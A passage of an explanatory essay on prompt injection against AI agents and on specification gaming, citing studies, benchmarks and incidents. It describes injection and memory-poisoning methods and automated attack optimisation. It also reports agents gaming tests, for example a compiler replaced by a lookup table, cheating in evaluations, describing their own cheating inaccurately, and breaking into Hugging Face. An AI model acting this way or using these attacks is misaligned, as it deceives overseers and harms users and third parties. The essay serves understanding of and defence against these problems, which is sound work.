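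This flaw was in ordinary web software, of a kind security teams have been fixing for decades, rather than in how the model reads text. It let a planted instruction send data out by a route that Lockdown Mode was supposed to block. In March the same company had found another overlooked route, which Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) traces to the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. ChatGPT's many features create many such routes, and its maker has to find all of them.

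OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the setting on, data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques, and a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong. The setting also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026) concludes that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode must lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI says the setting makes ChatGPT safer but less useful, a trade that makes sense for people at high risk and is unnecessary for most others.

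### Training and filtering

The easiest defences leave the agent's abilities alone and try to make the model ignore planted instructions. A provider can mark outside text more clearly, train the model on examples of injections, or screen the text with a classifier before the model reads it, as Microsoft did with Copilot. Such a classifier needs good collections of real injections for training, and Ravia notes that these are scarce.

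Even a filter that catches 99% of planted emails will miss about ten if a fraudster writes to 1,000 employees, and one may be enough if the fraudster only wants a price list.

Researchers often measure these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with mail, banking, travel and team chat. It pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations. After each run, a program checks what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money or sent an email, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own account.

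*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used 80 of these pairs to find out how well an attacker can automate the work. Let f be all the text that the attacker can't change, a the planted text, and y the response that the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for the a that makes y most likely:

maximise over a: P(y | f with a inserted)

This is the same kind of problem as finding the best small change to an image, except that the attacker chooses words. The researchers tried two methods. The first followed the gradient of a model whose weights they had. In the second, another language model wrote an injection, was given the agent's response, and tried again. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the second method 45.2%.

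GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, resisted these attacks much better. The writing method's average success rate against it was about 5%, although it succeeded within four independent attempts in 30% of cases. Injections the researchers developed on small models failed to transfer to GPT-5, whereas altered images that fool one classifier often fool others. Attackers therefore can't rely on practicing against a free model and may have to pay for access to the target model.

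An attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so the researchers also searched for injections that work across many tasks. These did at least as well as injections tailored to a single task. Our fraudster could therefore prepare the email without knowing that the manager would ask for a summary on Monday.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that stops most of a fixed set of attacks may still fail, because attackers can adapt to it, as they did with many defences for image classifiers.

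In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, including gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The human testers, who came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, beat every defence they faced.

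The 12 defences included some that rely on special wording around outside text, extra training, filters, or a secret check. Determined attackers got past nearly all of them. Each defence depends on a model judging text correctly, which seems to matter more than the kind of defence. The attackers did have generous resources and could make many attempts. A filter that only an expert can beat will still stop many crude attacks, but a company shouldn't trust an agent with its bank credentials just because a filter protects it.

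### Limiting what planted text can cause

The alternative is to assume that some planted instructions will fool the model and to design the system to limit the harm they can do. Lockdown Mode is a blunt version of this. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a more precise one, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Several of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

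CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise the weekend's mail and send the summary to an assistant. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the mail, summarise it, and send the result to the assistant. The second model reads the mail and writes the summary, but it has no tools. The fraudster's paragraph reaches only the second model, which can't search for a price list or send one, and the program has no step that does either.

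The fraudster could still exploit the data that passes between the steps. If the manager had asked the agent to reply to the organiser at the address given in the email, the fraudster would control that address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter, ordinary software that labels each item with its source and with the people who may see it. Before every action, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. If one rule were that price lists can go only to colleagues, the interpreter would block the message. No model takes part in that decision, so the email's wording cannot change it.

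Security people call this information-flow control and used it long before language models existed. Adversa AI recommends something similar for Grok, with checks on any tool call whose contents come from a fetched page.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Some of the lost usefulness is hard to avoid. If the manager tells the agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the system may have to keep asking the user for approval. A manager who already signs two hundred expense recommendations a month will probably approve most of these requests.

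### Attacks that remain

A guarantee about an agent's actions doesn't rule out every attack. Chang and colleagues consider an invoice with a planted instruction to report a total of $50 when the real total is $500. An agent that follows the instruction takes no unauthorised action. It reads the invoice and writes a summary, as the user asked, but gives the wrong total. Restricting the agent's tools can't prevent this, because the harm comes from the false total in the summary.

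Injected instructions can also persist in an assistant's memory. In one documented case that Chang and colleagues analyse, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to save a malicious rule in its long-term memory. Copilot still produced the summary the user had asked for, and the rule influenced later conversations. By then the rule no longer looked like outside text, because it came from the assistant's own memory. A system that tracks sources needs to keep tracking them when text is saved to memory and retrieved, or deleting the original document won't help.

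Few tests cover such cases. Chang and colleagues compared nine collections of test attacks and found that most concentrate on a simple type, in which one visible, plainly worded instruction takes effect immediately and does not persist. One collection contains 208,095 different attacks, but they all come from four scenarios. Of the possible pairings of attack features, 13% appear in none of the nine collections. When the researchers altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill some of the gaps, they found successful attacks that the original cases had missed. A defence can therefore score very well on a very large test without having been tested against the attacks that a particular company should worry about.

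The labels can also be wrong. An information-flow design restricts text from untrusted sources, and somebody has to decide which sources those are. Most companies would trust mail from colleagues, which helps an attacker who has broken into a colleague's account. A file can also become trusted when someone moves it. If the accounts department saves a supplier's invoice to the company's shared drive, the agent may then treat it as an internal document, even though it still contains the supplier's hidden instruction.

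## Specification gaming by the AI system itself

An expense assistant may approve every claim without anyone attacking it. Its provider wants correct decisions, but checking a decision takes about as long as making it, so the provider counts the claims closed per hour instead. This count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for correct decisions.

Specification gaming starts when training optimises a proxy for the intended goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training reinforces a trick that scores well just as it reinforces good work.

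Suppose one claim in ten deserves rejection, and the company values a correct decision at 1 point and a wrong one at −20. An early version of the assistant reads every receipt and closes 40 claims an hour, all correctly, for 40 points. A later version reads faster and correctly closes 60, for 60 points. Training then produces a version that approves claims unread and closes 600 an hour. Of these, 540 are correct and 60 are wrong, for a total of 540 − 1,200 = −660 points. The proxy, claims closed per hour, rose at every step, but the true value rose only at first and then fell below zero.

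Researchers have seen specification gaming in experiments. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting bonus items. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that scored it.

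### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy π is a rule for how to act in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A change in behaviour, such as switching from 60 careful decisions to 600 careless ones, can raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

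Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no change that raises the proxy score leaves fewer rooms clean.

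That safety disappears if the robot can clean each room with some probability. For example, if it raises its chance of cleaning the attic from 50% to 60% but cuts its chance of cleaning the kitchen from 100% to 80%, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the true value falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy chooses its actions by probability, some small change to it will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and changing the probabilities can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction.

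The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result still holds among only those policies that do almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms that the robot can clean if it never acts at random. For any such list whose policies differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking.

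A proxy that is hackable in the theorem's sense may never be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it conflicts with the true reward only over behaviour that training would never discover. As an example of such behaviour, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

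*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition based on a reference policy, such as the model before this round of training. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, which rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly choose. Reward hacking occurs only if the policy that does best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, an assistant that approves everything would be reward hacking, but one that becomes much faster and slightly less accurate might not be.

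### A compiler that could not compile

Software developers increasingly give an AI agent a description of a program and a set of automated tests, and accept what passes. The tests are a proxy for a working program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far they can mislead, using 30 programming tasks that range from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as

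gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote only looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

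The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table instead of the compiler.

Such blatant cases were rare. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gap between their visible and hidden test scores usually came from features that worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts shared no information. Larger programs did worse. Among the most severe cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

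*SpecBench* is better evidence of how much test results overstate quality than of how often agents cheat. A badly built database isn't obviously gaming, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measures skill.

### Eight settings for reasoning models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a narrower definition, under which an action is gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings in which a model could take such actions, five of them unrelated to coding.

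In one test, a customer-service model must offer every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a data-entry model must summarise an article from an empty file, with information that the answer will be checked only for its format. Inventing a summary instead of reporting the problem counts as gaming.

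All the leading models tested, most of them from 2025, gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

The most useful experiment compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of this training used mathematics and coding problems, so the pattern suggests that models learn to game in training and then do so in new tasks. But some of the increase may come from greater skill, because the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to game it.

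### Planted shortcuts and broken rules

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents break an expectation of honest work. The wording or context of each agent task makes that expectation clear. Each task also offers a shortcut, usually a planted clue that leads to someone else's answer. Coming across the clue doesn't count as cheating, but deliberately opening the answer does.

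In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After a checker rejected seven designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file with its next command.

Of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. Each score is an average over ten categories, and an agent's behaviour could differ sharply between them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks, where the shortcut was a file that supposedly contained a proof. The software around the model also affected the score. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its provider's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative, in a comparison that left out one category.

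These figures do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Several of the tasks are practically impossible to complete honestly. The protein checker accepts only the planted designs, and a checker for counting jigsaw pieces rejects the correct count. The wording of the instructions can also change how often agents cheat. In a related chess test, the original instructions asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which none could do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess program fell from 90% to 15%.

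The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in the tests it uses to measure models' hacking skill. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An automated monitor searched the records of each run for attempts to cheat.

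All five models attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, from 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With this many runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three GPT models, but probably not the difference between the top and bottom of the table. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

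Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

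### Why the rates can't be compared

The four studies count different things:

| Study | What counts as gaming | Failed attempts | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing a larger share of visible tests than of hidden ones | Don't count | Count |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An unintended action that scores highly | Usually don't count | Usually don't count |
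| Phan and colleagues | Breaking a stated or implied expectation of honest work | Often count | Don't count |
| AISI | Leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal | Count | Count if the model misunderstood the rules |

The expense assistant that approves every claim is gaming its task under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, because its behaviour is unintended and scores highly. Under AISI's definition, it is cheating only if approving a claim unread is out of scope or against the rules.

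These differences also partly explain why the studies seem to disagree about how capability affects specification gaming. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, Phan and colleagues found less cheating in earlier models, and AISI found no clear trend. A stronger model is better at building a database that works, which reduces the gap in *SpecBench*. It is also better at searching a computer, which gives it more chances to cheat in *CheatBench*. Search ability doesn't fully explain the *CheatBench* result, though, because the earlier models also used fewer of the clues they did find.

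### When gaming turns into hacking

Agents look for shortcuts even when none exist. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, after blocking internet access and removing every trace of the real solution. Nearly every model still searched for it, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui didn't count routine browsing of a project's history as cheating, since engineers do that every day. Gui thinks the models learned to search for solutions as a shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiment did not examine how the models were trained.

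OpenAI's training records provide more direct evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a program but instead exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. During the same training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken.

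In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. This was hacking in the narrow sense, since the agents entered another company's systems without permission, but it arose from an attempt to satisfy a score. A score gives an agent no reason to avoid such a shortcut unless the people who design the score penalise it.

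OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident and says training had reinforced similar behaviour. It also cites tasks that offered no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. AISI had a similar incident on a smaller scale when it accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

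### Remedies

Hidden tests exposed the false compiler at once. But they stop working if the developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on them, because they then become another target. They can also miss the same errors as the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, with a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs as its target. The compiler passed them all but failed many of the *SpecBench* tests that contain invalid code, which a compiler should reject. The original collection checked only valid programs.

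Giving the agent more tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Designers can also improve the objective. The expense company's provider could stop giving credit beyond 60 claims an hour. This would remove the advantage of approving claims unread, but careful work would earn no extra credit, so the provider would still need to check some decisions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still get through.

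*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired proxy isn't hackable by the looser definition. Skalse and colleagues' stricter result suggests that designers shouldn't count on a perfect proxy. The researchers recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained model before deploying it.

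Clearer instructions are the cheapest remedy and sometimes a very effective one. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to each task:

| Agent | Original wording | "Don't cheat!" | Request for own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

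Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had similar success when they prohibited the exact trick that each setting allowed. A company usually can't do that because it doesn't know every trick in advance. The researchers also told models what to do if a task was impossible. In the data-entry setting, this instruction cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. It worked less well for coding.

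Changing the training addresses the cause more directly. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a summary in which OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

But such a grader is itself a proxy. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. AISI considers it a more fundamental fix to train models not to cheat than to monitor them, but warns that this may not be easy, since developers have known about the behaviour for more than a year.

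### Whether a design fault can be an exploit

Some people would call all of this bad design, because the system delivered the closed claims that the provider asked for and nobody misused or exploited anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, took a similar view of the Hugging Face incident, telling Fortune (2026) that the model had not deviated from its goal but had followed it in the cleverest way it could think of. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the real source of risk is the freedom of action that people give a model, rather than the model itself.

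This view rightly holds the people who build and run a system responsible, since only they can change its score or its permissions. It also fits some of the evidence well. The database whose parts didn't work together was poorly engineered and passed weak tests, and calling it an exploit adds little.

It fits other cases badly. Unlike ordinary faults, reward hacking can get worse with further training, because the model can become better at exploiting a flawed score. Some agents also had information about what people wanted and acted against it. One opened a colleague's file just after writing that it shouldn't. Better wording might have prevented that, but the agent had not misunderstood the wording it was given.

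A design fault and an exploit can also occur together, as when a burglar uses a broken lock. The distinction matters because a provider that sees only a design fault will correct the score and continue training, which may lead the model to another flaw. A provider that also expects exploitation will correct the score and limit how much the assistant can pay out in a day.

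## Specification gaming by people whom an AI system judges

People also game the rules that an AI system applies to them, as the expense company's staff did when they split a €180 dinner into two claims. Anyone an AI system judges has a reason to find out what it rewards. A job applicant might copy phrases from the advertisement, and a driver might brake more gently because an insurer's app counts hard stops. Adapting in this way is often harmless, but it can make the system's decisions much less accurate.

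### A model of when people fake

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that this would stop working once parents knew about it, because they could cheaply fill an attic with unread books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

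Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule f. A person with features x, such as a number of books, can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the decision that x′ receives. Someone who would otherwise fail therefore changes x to x′ only if x′ passes and the gain from passing exceeds c(x, x′). The institution knows this and looks for the rule whose decisions, after everyone has adapted, best match what people's original features deserved.

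Suppose an employer wants applicants whose true score on a skills test is at least 50. A pass is worth 20 to an applicant and each faked point costs 2, so an applicant will fake up to ten points to pass, assuming that those who would only break even still do it. With a pass mark of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more passes. If the employer raises the mark to 60, only people with a true score of 50 or more pass, which is the group it wanted. But an applicant with a true score of 55, who passed honestly before, now has to fake five points at a cost of 10.

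Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people must pay to pass the social burden. If 30 of every 100 qualified applicants have true scores spread evenly between 50 and 60, the burden looks like this:

| Pass mark | True scores that pass | Cost to an honest 55 | Social burden per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
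| 50 | 40 and above | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 0 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 50 and above | 10 | 3 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general, as long as looking more qualified takes more effort or money. Any rule that handles gaming better than the ordinary one also increases the social burden. They suggest that institutions should often settle for something in between, like the mark of 55, which lets in some unqualified people but burdens the qualified ones much less.

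The burden can also fall unevenly. If some applicants must pay 4 for each faked point, they can afford only five. When the pass mark is 60, one of them with a true score of 52 fails, while an equally skilled applicant who pays 2 per point passes. Milli and colleagues found that making a rule more robust to gaming widens such gaps between groups, using US credit scores as an illustration. Even people who would repay a loan open extra credit lines just to raise their scores.

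Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best rule in cases like the books, where the cost is the price of the extra ones, but they prove that for costs in general even a nearly optimal rule can be too hard to compute. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated costs were quite inaccurate.

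### Gaming and real improvement

In this model every change is fake, but an applicant can also raise a test score by learning more. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a change as gaming if it alters the system's prediction without altering the quality the system is meant to predict, and as improvement if it alters both. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's ranking but not their skill.

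A scoring rule can encourage either real improvement or gaming, depending on which raises the score more for the same effort. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only. If only the test counts, a student who cares only about the grade will cheat, because cheating adds 3 points an hour to the grade and study adds 2. If the two marks count equally, the same student will study, because study still adds 2 points an hour and either kind of cheating adds only 1.5.

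If an hour of cheating added 5 points instead, changing the weights wouldn't help. A student could spend half an hour on each kind of cheating and gain 2.5 points on each mark, which beats an hour of study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the marks is enough to encourage study.

The teacher needs to know how studying and cheating affect marks, but an employer usually knows much less about its applicants. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the desired quality. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds to the model the possibility that applicants don't fully understand the rule either. However, *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*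 (2020) proposes using people's responses to a rule to learn which features matter. If applicants rush to make open-source contributions and those hired turn out no better at programming, the company learns that it was rewarding the wrong feature.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to these chatbots in their papers, using white or microscopic type. The text looks like blank space to a person, but a chatbot reads it and may follow it, because language models can't reliably tell content from commands.

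*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 preprints (papers posted online by their authors) that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Most demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three outlined the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many used almost identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time, but an author can add an instruction for the reviewers and delete it before publication.

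Later cases fit that suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with an instruction inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a different paper, which a biomechanics journal had published with the hidden text still in it. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher found a breach of its editorial policies. According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), the authors confirmed that they had added the text to a revised manuscript.

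Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Nobody knows how many papers have been accepted because of hidden instructions.

Authors may not need hidden text to game an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers, without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. The new abstract succeeded more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection. It also raised the scores for soundness and significance, which the wording of an abstract shouldn't affect.

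Gaming of AI reviewers matters more as their reviews become more useful. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. If journals start to rely on AI reviews, authors will have a much stronger reason to tailor their papers to AI reviewers, which may judge those papers less well than papers written for people.

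### Hidden text in job applications

The best evidence on job applications comes from 196,682 real résumés in the systems of hireEZ, a recruitment software company. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden text aimed at screening software in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In over 90% of these, applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instruction to a model.

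Job applicants hid keywords in their résumés before language models were used for screening. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the decline. The estimated number of such résumés grew because people sent more applications. The researchers write in their summary that the practice has become noticeably more common in the past one to two years, but this is true only of the estimated number.

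*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments that added self-promotional text to résumés without claiming any new qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. Much of the gain therefore disappears once everyone uses it. When candidates differed more in quality, the text helped less on average, though it occasionally put a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

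### Content written for AI search

AI search tools read web pages and write an answer, often with a recommendation. Sellers who used to compete for a high place in a list of links now try to get the model to use and cite their pages, which the trade calls generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, notes that helpful rewriting and prompt injection both work by changing the text that the model reads.

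Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested what happens when the seller of a flawed product rewrites the pages about it. They tried 22 kinds of rewriting on 600 recommendation tasks. The most effective kind increased how often the flawed product was recommended by 83.2 percentage points. This is a worst case, since the experiment assumed that the model had already retrieved the seller's pages. In practice, the seller must also get the pages retrieved, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that four live AI search engines cited very different pages for the same question.

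People can get AI search engines to retrieve their content by publishing a great deal of it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a paid network on three Chinese platforms where users post their own articles. They linked 1,985 accounts to it and inferred 466,357 promotional placements. Across nine American and Chinese AI search engines, the network accounted for 4.5% to 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. Filters that judged each article by its content weren't enough, because the signs of coordination were in the accounts.

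### Where adaptation becomes injection or fraud

In all three settings, people start with harmless changes and can go on to planted instructions or lies:

| Setting | Adaptation | Prompt injection | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Rewording an abstract | Hiding an instruction to praise the paper | Reporting experiments that nobody ran |
| Job applications | Describing real skills in the employer's terms | Hiding an instruction to recommend the applicant | Claiming skills or jobs that the applicant never had |
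| AI search | Making a product page clearer | Planting an instruction to recommend the product | Passing off paid promotion as independent opinion |

Fraud is possible without hidden text or a model that obeys instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that AI agents had written without doing any experiments.

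Hidden keywords are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues call them "data injection" and count them as prompt injection, but a concealed list of skills gives the model no instruction, and it isn't false if the applicant has the skills. It is objectionable because the screening software and the recruiter receive different documents. Baxi and colleagues stretch the term "prompt injection" further, to include self-promotion that claims nothing new. Their definition would also cover much ordinary career advice.

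People can also defeat a rule's purpose openly and truthfully. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the example of electricity markets in which software sets prices by a known method. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance to push prices up, as Manheim says the energy company Enron did legally. The staff with the €180 dinner do something similar, since both of their receipts are genuine.

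### Remedies and what they cost

Many institutions keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that this works for long, because outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, and they note that insiders have an unfair advantage until then. Secrecy can also mislead the institution. Suppose the employer raises its pass mark to 60 to allow for faking, without telling applicants, who still believe it is 50. Applicants with true scores in the fifties see no need to fake, so they all fail, although the employer meant the higher mark to let them through. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses this kind of mistake, in which an institution hides its rule but assumes that people will respond as if they knew it.

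Audits can catch hidden text by comparing what software extracts from a file with what a person sees on the page. Zhang and colleagues' cheaper detector does this for about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. In one test it flagged 793 résumés, and they estimate that about 110 of these were innocent. False alarms typically came from decorative lettering and fragments from file conversion. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would reject some people because of the template they chose. General prompt-injection detectors did far worse. Two missed at least 93% of the hidden text, and a third flagged nearly every résumé.

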